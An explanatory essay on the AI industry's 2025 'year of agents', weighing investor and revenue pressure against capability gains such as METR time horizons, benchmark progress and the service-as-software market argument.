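# Commercial and investor pressure behind the 2025 "year of agents"

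## What was promised for 2025, and two explanations of it

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools or a computer, with little human direction between steps. OpenAI's best-known product, ChatGPT, was then mainly a chatbot that answered typed questions. That winter the leaders of other frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, made similar forecasts, and "the year of agents" became the industry's name for 2025. The two main explanations of why they all turned to agents at once are that they needed the revenue they expected from agents, and that their models had just become good enough to work as agents.

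A month before Altman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a model for an "agentic era" in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*. He described agentic models as ones that think several steps ahead and act for a user under the user's supervision. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, forecast that ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", as Axios reported in *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). Also at Davos, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a "virtual collaborator" that would write and test code, message coworkers, draft documents and check in with its user periodically. He suspected, but would not promise, that a strong version would come that year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough*. On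 January 29, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that 2025 would be the year it became possible to build an AI engineer about as good as a mid-level human one, according to the transcript in Steiner (2025), *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*.

These people were all selling something, and it matters who they were speaking to. The most expansive forecast came from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI models run on. In a keynote, Huang called agents "the new digital workforce" and a "multi-trillion-dollar opportunity" (Seipel, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI agents are 'a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity'*). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later recalled that the company had begun talking about a year of agents in the third or fourth quarter of 2024 and that the industry then adopted the term. TelecomTalk quoted Friar insisting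 that OpenAI was not selling ahead of what it had.

Forecasts like these cannot show which explanation is right. An executive who needs capital has a reason to announce that agents have arrived, and so does one whose models really can act. Both motives often appear in the same text. Altman wrote of a new paradigm of models capable of complex reasoning, and also of needing "such a crazy amount of capital". Zuckerberg said, within a few sentences, that an engineering agent was becoming possible, that its market was potentially very large, and that whichever company built it first would have an advantage in AI research.

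The year did not go as forecast. The Information reported that OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent missed internal goals, and the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that nothing comparable to the agents for programming had appeared for other kinds of work. His conclusion is roughly fair, but it leaves two things to explain: why the companies announced general agents before they had them, and why programming was the exception.

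### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

One of Weil's examples was a restaurant reservation. Someone who asks a chatbot for a table for four on Friday at seven gets a few suggestions, and then has to open the booking site and reserve the table themselves. An agent opens the site itself and, if seven o'clock is full, tries half past seven or the next restaurant. It then types in a name and phone number, reads the confirmation page and reports back.

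The engineering behind this is fairly simple. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for software developers, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand and the model carries out each one, whereas in an agent the model chooses the steps. It uses a tool, gets back a result (a web page, an error message, the output of a program), and uses that result to decide what to do next, repeating this until the task is done or it reaches a limit the programmer has set.

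Reliability is the hard part. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data officer, told Axios in *2026 is AI's "show me the money" year* that a multi-step solution is only accurate if every step is. Suppose that a task takes 20 steps, that each succeeds independently with probability *p*, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then *p* to the power of 20, which is about 36% when *p* is 95% and about 82% when *p* is 99%. So a modest improvement in the model, hardly noticeable to someone asking it single questions, can turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually works. Real agents are less fragile than this because a model that notices an error can go back and fix it, but models had to acquire that ability too.

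### How frontier developers are financed

OpenAI was spending far more than it earned when Altman made the forecast. In 2024 it had revenue of $3.7 billion and costs of $12.48 billion, including $7.81 billion for research and development, according to audited accounts that Zitron (2026) obtained for *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. In 2025 revenue more than tripled to $13.07 billion, but costs rose to $34 billion, and the operating loss grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion.

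Investors cover most of a gap like that. They buy newly issued shares, and the price they pay implies a value for the whole company, called its valuation. In December 2026, OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. The new investors would get about 1.6% of the company, which would be valued at about 36 times its expected revenue for the year. Investors pay that much because they expect more revenue later, so the company's forecasts (in this case, that revenue would triple in 2027) are a large part of what it has to offer them.

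The need for computing power makes the pressure worse, because data centers take years to build and developers have to commit to them before knowing what they will earn. In the same month as the agent forecasts, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center plan backed by SoftBank and Oracle (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026, the company was projecting about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure up to 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*), though partners finance much of the building.

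The same projection had OpenAI's revenue reaching $350 billion in 2030. Earning that from standard ChatGPT subscriptions, at $20 a month, would take nearly 1.5 billion subscribers. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 35 million paying users in a given week, according to The Information. This calculation is crude and leaves out OpenAI's other sources of income, but it suggests why a developer would want to sell something much more expensive than a chatbot.

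These companies often use two measures when they discuss money. One is annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically the latest month multiplied by 12. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the industry closely, collected figures that put Anthropic's run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $47 billion in May 2026. The second figure means that Anthropic was taking in around $4 billion a month, but not that the next eleven months would match. One unusual month can distort the run rate. Willison cites an Axios story in which an anonymous consultant described a client that spent half a billion dollars in a month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. If the story is true, that client's spending added $6 billion to the run rate calculated from that month.

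Total addressable market is the most revenue a company could earn in a year, if it won every possible sale in its market. Start-ups cite it when pitching to investors, and companies about to go public use it to justify valuations far above their current sales, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market' is worth $30 trillion*. The figure depends almost entirely on how the company defines its market. Uber claimed $6 trillion in 2019 by counting travel in private cars and on public transport worldwide, and some analysts dismissed the figure as marketing.

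For AI developers, the market that matters is labor. Ordinary business software makes employees more productive, and customers compare its price with that of other software, but they can compare the price of an agent that completes the work with wages. Investors call selling such agents labor substitution, and in 2024 some of them already valued the opportunity at $4.6 trillion. Anthropic's figure of more than $30 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States, counts all the work that AI models could do. Nolan quotes one investor who thinks professionals will read the figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own models of Anthropic's cash flow, while small investors may take it literally.

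### The two explanations

The commercial explanation is that developers built agents when they did because of pressure from revenue needs, investors, customers and rivals. Its four parts can be right or wrong separately. First, developers had revenue targets that chatbots were unlikely to meet. Second, their valuations depended on AI replacing human labor, which requires a product that does the work. Axios' *AI+* newsletter (2025) complained in January that business leaders kept calling agents "AI workers" and "AI employees". Third, businesses were asking for agents. Anthropic said that it had worked with dozens of teams building them during 2024, and some sellers of customer-service agents charged only for the cases that their agents resolved. Fourth, each launch by a rival gave developers more to lose by waiting.

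The part about business demand initially looks the weakest of the four. Around the turn of 2026, Axios found that businesses had hesitated to give much work to models that still made mistakes. But this doesn't show what businesses had told the developers a year earlier, when the decisions were made.

The capability explanation is that agents came in 2025 because models had just become able to act, and that they would have come then under other incentives too. Anthropic wrote in its guide that agents were appearing in real use as language models got better at understanding complicated inputs, planning, using tools reliably and recovering from errors. The newest systems were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed) to work through a problem at length before answering. Axios linked Weil's forecast to these skills. Google's announcement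 was more guarded. Its browser agent, Project Mariner, had completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test on real websites, but Google conceded that the agent was slow and not always accurate, and claimed only that using a browser this way was "becoming technically possible".

The two explanations overlap, because investors' money bought the computing that made the models capable, and developers chose which abilities to train. Pichai, for example, wrote that Google had spent the previous year investing in more agentic models. They differ on whether agents would still have arrived in 2025 if the companies that owned the models of late 2024 had had no losses to cover and no competitors.

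### Four tests

Nobody can run that experiment, but the record can bear on it in four places.

The order of events can help to distinguish the two explanations. If investors were already valuing companies on the wages agents might replace while agents still failed at most tasks, demand for agents came before the ability, which supports the commercial explanation. If the argument for replacing paid labor spread only once agents worked, investors were reacting to a technical change. However, order does not prove cause. Investors are paid to anticipate, and an early argument could have been a good guess about where the research was going.

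If losses drove the turn to agents, companies under less financial pressure should have built them later, or not at all. Meta made a net profit of $20.8 billion in the last quarter of 2024, and Google had a large advertising business to draw on, while OpenAI depended on its next funding round. Google's announcement in December 2024 is an early sign against this explanation. But Google still faced commercial pressure from rivals, so the comparison tests the effect of needing revenue much better than the effect of competition. Universities and non-profit laboratories would make a cleaner comparison if they had models as good.

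Another way to compare the two explanations is to ask whether developers built the agents that were worth most or those that were easiest to train. Anthropic said agents do well at code because automated tests show whether a solution works and the agent can use the results to try again. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that other office work is "10 times messier". But programmers are also expensive, so an investor adding up wages would have picked software too. The early success of coding agents would therefore be expected under either explanation. The useful evidence lies in work that is valuable but hard to train for, or easy to train for but worth little.

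The last test is what developers did when investors and customers wanted a product that the model was not yet reliable enough for. Launching it anyway, and keeping money and staff on it after it disappointed, would point to commercial pressure. Holding it back, or moving resources to whatever the models did well, would suggest that the models' abilities set the limits. What developers did over the following months is stronger evidence than a single launch, because they also release early versions to learn from users.

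Which explanation is right matters to arguments about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale. An agent can do damage directly, while a chatbot mostly needs a person to act on its words. TIME reported that Amodei told an audience at Davos that people would ask whether the new systems were safe and whether they were "wreaking havoc". If incentives drove the shift to agents, then changing the incentives could slow or redirect it. Governments could make developers liable for what their agents do, large customers could demand evidence of safety before buying, and rivals could agree on conditions for release. If the shift follows from capability, it is harder to avoid. Anyone with a sufficiently good model can make an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop, so restraint would have to apply to the training of models, or else safety work would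 have to assume that agents are coming. It is also possible that capability made agents likely sooner or later, and commercial pressure decided how soon they were released and how well they were tested first.

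## 2016 to early 2025: agents in research, and when they began to work

Researchers were trying to build agents years before anyone could sell one. In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, which let an AI program use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual mouse and keyboard. OpenAI was still a nonprofit at the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). Most of Universe's thousand environments were simple games, but OpenAI's announcement, *Universe* (2016), mentions managing a user's email and calendar as future tasks. In one environment, the agent already had to find a specified flight on a recorded copy of a booking site. The credits for the first results include Dario Amodei, who described the "virtual collaborator" at Davos eight years later.

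OpenAI soon made agents part of its official purpose. Its Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered in April 2018, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chatbot could not meet this definition however well it answered questions, because it would not be doing the work.

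The definition is also economic, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. A researcher pursuing AGI in the Charter's sense and an executive hoping to sell replacements for paid labor would build much the same system. In the Charter, OpenAI also anticipated needing "substantial resources". Less than a year later, Brockman and Sutskever repeated the definition in *The OpenAI Mission* while announcing OpenAI LP, a new legal structure meant to raise more capital. So OpenAI's interest in agents is older than the revenue pressure of 2025, but it has depended on investors since 2019 at the latest.

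After Universe, which OpenAI later abandoned, the research moved to language models. In December 2021 OpenAI presented WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through a text-only browser and quoted what it found. OpenAI trained it on recordings of people doing the same task, and then on human judgments of its answers. In September 2022 the start-up Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that clicked and typed in a web browser to carry out written requests. A month later Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, so that each result can change the plan. All three came before ChatGPT, and Adept had raised $65 million by then, so some investors were already backing agents.

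AutoGPT is better evidence for the capability explanation. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published this free program in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It ran GPT-4 in a loop where the model split a goal into steps, attempted one, read the result and prompted itself again. Within weeks it was among the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but users found that it tended to repeat the same steps and rarely finished anything substantial. By the spring of 2023, then, anyone could build an agent and many people wanted one, with or without a business plan, but the model was not capable enough.

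### Why the early agents failed

The agents of 2016 began with no knowledge. OpenAI described the usual procedure as letting an agent "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials while it learned to repeat whatever earned a reward. That can work in a racing game, where random driving sometimes scores points. But an agent that presses random keys will almost never book a flight, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. OpenAI got around this problem on some of its browser tasks by having the agent imitate human demonstrations.

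Rewards were also scarce. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in the release had a reward function, and OpenAI had to train a separate network to read scores off the screen. That method would not work for a task like managing an inbox, which has no on-screen score. OpenAI conceded that solving Universe would take an agent "far outside the reach of current techniques".

Language models removed the first obstacle, since a model trained on much of the web can identify what a booking form is for. But the models still made too many mistakes to complete long tasks. If every step has to succeed, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* has an even chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps. That is about 13 steps at 95%, 69 at 99% and almost 700 at 99.9%. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with the same chance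 of success.

This arithmetic treats each step as independent, so it overestimates how reliable early agents were. A model's mistake stays in the text it reads before choosing its next step, and can make another mistake more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answered without reasoning first. In "thinking" mode, however, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 model was still relatively stable at the hundredth turn.

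Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, saw a similar difference when they read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They sorted 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Twelve of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, which succeeded at more tasks and so failed at harder ones.

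### What changed in 2024

The main change was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. A developer gives a language model a large collection of these problems, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming tasks with automated tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program checks the results. The developer then adjusts the model to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely, and repeats this on a very large scale. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. Going back over a doubtful step tends to produce right answers, so the model learns to do it more often, and an agent needs to do the same to recover from its own errors.

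OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. It reported that, on the first attempt, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 12%. The venture capital firm Sequoia soon cited o1 in its case for investing in agents. OpenAI said little about its training method, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own. DeepSeek had rewarded an experimental model only for correct answers and proper formatting, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71% during training.

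Developers could apply the same procedure to attempts that included actions. A model might run a program or search the web halfway through a problem, and the developer would still reward only the outcome. This teaches the model both how and when to use a tool. OpenAI trained o3, the successor to o1, this way. For code, the automated tests that programmers had already written supplied the environment.

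Models needed additional training to control a screen. Developers showed the model a screenshot and trained it to reply with an action and a position, such as a click at certain coordinates. The model then received a new screenshot showing the result. OpenAI had built essentially the same interface for Universe, but the newer agents could read the page. Products that worked this way came out between October 2024 and July 2025.

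### The benchmark record

Academic researchers wrote tests for agents well before any model could pass them. WebArena, which Shuyan Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon published in July 2023, has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. SWE-bench, by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, followed that October with 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source programming projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem and must write a change that passes the project's tests. Tianbao Xie and colleagues published OSWorld in April 2024, with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs such as spreadsheets.

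| Benchmark | Best score in the original paper | People | Turn of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% | 78.2% | 58.1% | 67.3% |
| SWE-bench | 2.0% | not measured | 71.7% | 93.9% |
| OSWorld | 12.2% | 72.4% | 38.1% | 79.6% |

The columns are not strictly comparable. Later SWE-bench scores use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness, and the 2026 scores for the other two tests use corrected versions. The scores for the turn of 2025 come from OpenAI, for o3 in December 2024 and its computer-using agent in January 2025. OpenAI also reported the 2026 WebArena score, for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported the other two 2026 scores, for Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, because many of the remaining problems had faulty tests and models had seen some of the solutions during training.

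Even so, the table is a good guide to which agents were ready when executives promised them. In programming, models had gone from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it in little more than a year. On a desktop computer, the best agent completed about half as many tasks as people did. A company guided only by these results would have launched a coding agent in 2025 and delayed a general assistant, perhaps until 2026.

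The choice of which test to report also mattered. OpenAI's computer-using agent completed 87% of tasks on WebVoyager, the test Google had cited for Project Mariner, but only 58.1% on WebArena. An investor who saw just the first number could reasonably have concluded that browser agents needed little more work.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take people, because a benchmark percentage does not show how much work a model can take over. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The 66 shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven are research engineering problems of eight hours each. METR had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks, and recorded more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers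 estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves.

They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The fit gives two numbers for each model: β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person.

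Models reached 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their horizon. If the factor is five, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, on 20% of five-hour tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) considered whether agents run a constant risk of failing in each minute of a task. A constant risk would make the factor about three, so it is a fair first approximation.

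But luck explains only some of the failures. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If independent slips caused all the failures, GPT-5 would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on most of these tasks. Some tasks evidently required something that GPT-5 could not do.

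Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had grown exponentially, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The estimated doubling time for 2024 models alone was 143 days.

The strongest evidence for the capability explanation is where this curve stood at the start of 2025. The researchers estimate that the shortest tasks that could be paid projects in their own right take about an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 55 minutes, and o3's was nearly two hours. Models therefore began to succeed about half the time at software tasks that could be sold on their own within months of the announcements.

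An hour on METR's scale can represent much less of an employee's time, though, because METR's contractors came to each task without knowing the code. On a small set of METR's own programming issues, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so a task that took a contractor an hour might take an experienced employee only three to 12 minutes. The models also did worse on "messier" tasks, which lack clear feedback or require the agent to seek out information, although they improved on these at a similar rate. Every task also had automatic scoring, and Ord points out that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that can be scored this way.

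Reasoning models did not cause a sudden break in the trend either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes having seen a reasonable case for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, because developers were increasing reinforcement learning so much. The horizon's doubling time did shorten, from 185 days in 2024 to about 135, but there was no very large jump.

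Agents nevertheless seemed to start working all at once, perhaps partly because tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Fithian (2026) found this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A fairly small improvement could therefore let models complete tasks across that whole range, and models were improving through that range in 2023 and 2024.

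### The trend since then

By the beginning of 2026 METR's test was becoming too easy for the best models. METR had added longer tasks, but acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the newest models failed relatively few of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

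METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, which probably affects the horizons more than their growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in METR's human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

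METR also tested models on work that a computer cannot score. It asked them to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the staff rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

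Data from inside the companies suggest a larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks that their own staff gave to models. At 80% success, these correspond to horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from a general index of capability, not from METR's own runs of the same models, so the exact ratios may be unreliable. However, METR and OpenAI have both reported that models do worse on real assignments than on tidy, checkable ones, which is consistent with the direction of the gap. In 2025, the same difference already separated coding agents from the general office agents that executives had promised.

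### Who decided what to train

This record dates the ability fairly well, but the ability also depended on what developers chose to build. Reinforcement learning improves a model at tasks for which someone has built an environment and a way of scoring. Clark (2016), writing in his newsletter *Import AI* while working at OpenAI, argued on the day of Universe's release that environments and computation were replacing fixed datasets as AI's "new strategic battleground". Eight years later developers had to decide which environments to build and how much computing to use on them. They put a great deal of both into programming, where tests were plentiful and wages were high.

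Their spending also affected when agents began to work. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and developers can no longer raise that share so quickly. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. But if the post is right about the cause, part of the acceleration came from developers moving money into reinforcement learning.

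By a rough calculation, getting from GPT-2's two seconds to one hour takes almost 11 doublings. At 207 days each, counting from February 2019, models reach an hour in the spring of 2025, which is about when they did. If each doubling had taken a fifth longer, they would have reached it in mid-2026. Kwa and colleagues expect that limits on computing could slow the trend, and OpenAI depended on outside capital for its computing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) includes "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" among the things OpenAI does that look weird.

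## 2024: the argument to investors for selling work instead of software

By the middle of 2024, investors were asking who would pay for all this computing. David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, had argued in *AI's $200B Question* in September 2023 that companies were building more capacity than they needed. He repeated the calculation in *AI's $600B Question* in June 2024, the week Nvidia became the world's most valuable company, and the figure had tripled.

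Cahn's calculation starts from Nvidia's data-center chip sales, which were heading for an annual rate of about $150 billion. Chips make up roughly half the cost of a data center, and energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest, so he doubled the figure to $300 billion. He then assumed that the businesses using the computing would earn a gross margin of 50%, with computing taking up the other half of their revenue, so he doubled the figure again to $600 billion.

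The revenue needed is 2*N* / (1 − *m*), where *N* is Nvidia's annual sales and *m* is the margin. A margin of 25% would lower it to $400 billion, and a margin of 75%, which is common for ordinary software, would raise it to $1.2 trillion. According to Buteau, who compiled Cahn's published remarks, the $600 billion is what one year's chips must bring in over their whole working lives. But if companies keep buying chips at the same rate, customers eventually have to spend that much every year.

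In mid-2024 they were spending far less than that. OpenAI had by far the largest AI revenue, at $3.4 billion a year. Cahn generously credited Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta with $10 billion each in new AI revenue and six other companies, including Tesla, with $5 billion each. Even after adding a few more companies, he was left with a $500 billion gap. He still expected AI to create a huge amount of value, but he worried that data centers, unlike railroads, have little pricing power and lose value quickly as better chips come out. He thought investors would take the losses and start-ups would benefit from cheap computing.

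Goldman Sachs published similar doubts that month in *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), which includes an interview with Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research. Covello expected companies to spend over $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and asked what trillion-dollar problem the spending would solve. He said that replacing low-paid workers with extremely expensive technology was the opposite of what had happened with the internet, which was cheaper than the alternatives from the start. His team had found that AI could update the historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

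The same report includes an estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by about 0.5% over ten years. He started with a study in which AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective within the decade, so AI would change only 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed average savings of 27% on those tasks. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, expected a 9% rise, mainly because he assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of tasks and that displaced workers would move into new jobs.

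Covello also said that investors' enthusiasm might begin to fade if important uses did not become more apparent in the next 12 to 18 months, or between June and December 2025. Eric Sheridan, a more optimistic colleague, said he could become more concerned if widely used consumer applications did not appear within six to 18 months. These remarks show that some investors were already getting impatient, though they may have had no effect on what developers promised for 2025.

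Some of Covello's technical doubts are out of date, such as his complaint that AI often produced nonsense when asked to summarize a document. His question about profits has stayed relevant longer. Lichtenberg (2026), in *At some point you've got to make money*, found him still asking it two years later.

### Service-as-software

One answer was that AI companies would earn their revenue from the money that businesses spend on people. Foundation Capital, another venture capital firm, had made this case in the spring of 2024. Most business software is sold as a service, which means customers rent access to a program and do the work themselves. Foundation Capital's *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift* describes the reverse, "service as software," in which the seller uses AI to do the work and is responsible for the result. Instead of selling an accounting program such as QuickBooks,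 a company would sell tax services performed by an AI accountant.

The attraction of selling work instead of software was the size of the market. Salesforce, one of the most successful software companies, sells software for organizing sales work, among other products, and had total revenue of about $35 billion a year. Businesses worldwide were paying $1.1 trillion a year in sales and marketing salaries, over 30 times as much.

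Foundation Capital put the whole opportunity at $4.6 trillion. Half of this was worldwide salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security, and human resources. Sales and engineering together made up about nine-tenths of the salaries, with software engineers and data scientists accounting for nearly $1 trillion. The other $2.3 trillion was spending on outsourced services, a figure Foundation Capital attributed to the research firm Gartner.

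The total is imprecise. Gartner's $2.3 trillion was a forecast of spending on IT services in 2028. Using its 2024 estimate of $1.5 trillion would reduce the total to $3.8 trillion. The two halves probably overlap, because an engineer at an Indian outsourcing company earns a salary while working on a contract that another company pays for. The credited source for the salary chart is Turing, a start-up in which Foundation Capital expresses confidence in the same essay. But correcting these problems would not change the order of magnitude, and businesses do spend far more on people than on software.

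By late summer Foundation Capital was using the number to reply directly to Cahn. In *The AI Hype*, it compares his "$600 billion question" with the $4.6 trillion opportunity and accuses the skeptics of missing the larger change. On these figures, AI companies could pay for the data centers by winning about 13% of the market.

Other investors made the same argument. Alex Rampell is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms. In August, his *Input Coffee, Output Code* (Rampell, 2024) compared the $300 billion a year that businesses spent on software with white-collar wages of "many, many trillions". He observed that earlier business software had mostly replaced filing cabinets. Workday, for instance, put personnel files into a database, but companies employed as many people in human resources as before. Rampell argued that software could now use the files itself.

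That autumn, Sequoia's *Generative AI's Act o1* described the change as a move from selling software per seat to selling work per outcome. Its main example was Sierra, a start-up whose agents answer customers' questions on companies' websites, with a charge for each problem resolved. According to ITPro's *Why agentic AI will be a huge money-spinner for big tech providers*, a chart in the essay showed AI software companies with $3 billion of a $10 trillion services market. By 2026 the idea was common enough that PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, predicted that software budgets would "merge with payroll".

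### Why the argument required agents

A company that buys its accountant a better program still has to pay the accountant. Sequoia's *Services*, a 2026 restatement of the argument, gives the example of a company that spends $10,000 a year on QuickBooks and $120,000 on an accountant to close the books. If an AI assistant lets the accountant work 20% faster, the time saved is worth $20,000, but the company cannot easily employ five-sixths of an accountant, so it may not save any money. It will probably compare the assistant's price with what it pays for QuickBooks. If an agent closes the books by itself, the company can stop paying the $120,000, so it would save money even if the agent cost $40,000.

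To charge a price based on wages, a seller needs an agent that can finish the job. Even with a better chatbot, an employee still has to finish it, so the customer pays out of the software budget.

Per-seat pricing also works badly for software that replaces its users. Take a company with 100 support staff, each of whom costs $50,000 and answers 10,000 questions a year, or $5 a question. At $100 per seat per month, its software supplier earns $120,000 a year. Suppose the supplier adds AI that answers half the questions, and the company cuts its support staff to 50. The company saves $2.5 million in wages, but the supplier's revenue falls to $60,000. If the supplier also charges $1 for each question the AI resolves, it earns another $500,000, and both sides are better off. (The 50 people who lost their jobs are not.)

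Charging for outcomes moves the risk of failure from the buyer to the seller. If each attempt costs the seller *c* in computing, and the customer pays *P* only for each success, the seller covers its computing costs when the success rate is above *c*/*P*. At 30 cents an attempt and $1 a success, that threshold is 30%. A rate that low is tolerable in customer service because an agent that gets stuck can pass the customer to a person, which Sequoia called a "graceful failure mode". A tax agent has no such fallback if nobody notices the mistake until an audit. It would have to be right nearly every time, or a person would have to check its work, which would make it an assistant again.

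Sequoia therefore recommended starting with a copilot, whose work a person checks, and using the experience to build an autopilot that works alone. The move from copilots to autopilots took longer than some of the writing of 2024 implied. According to Sequoia, the fastest-growing AI companies of 2025 were still selling copilots as tools to professionals.

### How much of a wage an agent can earn

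Sellers of agents would earn the full $4.6 trillion only if customers paid as much for an agent as for a person. There is little reason to expect this where sellers compete. Covello told Goldman that savings from AI would "just get arbitraged away", because a company's competitors could buy the same technology, so none of them could raise its margins. The same applies to agent companies, since they can all build on the same few models. Foundation Capital conceded part of this in a review a year later, *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity*, which describes the cost of building basic AI features as approaching zero.

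If competition pushes the price of automated work down to 10% of the wage, $4.6 trillion of labor yields $460 billion of revenue. That is less than Cahn's $600 billion, even if agents take over every job in the estimate.

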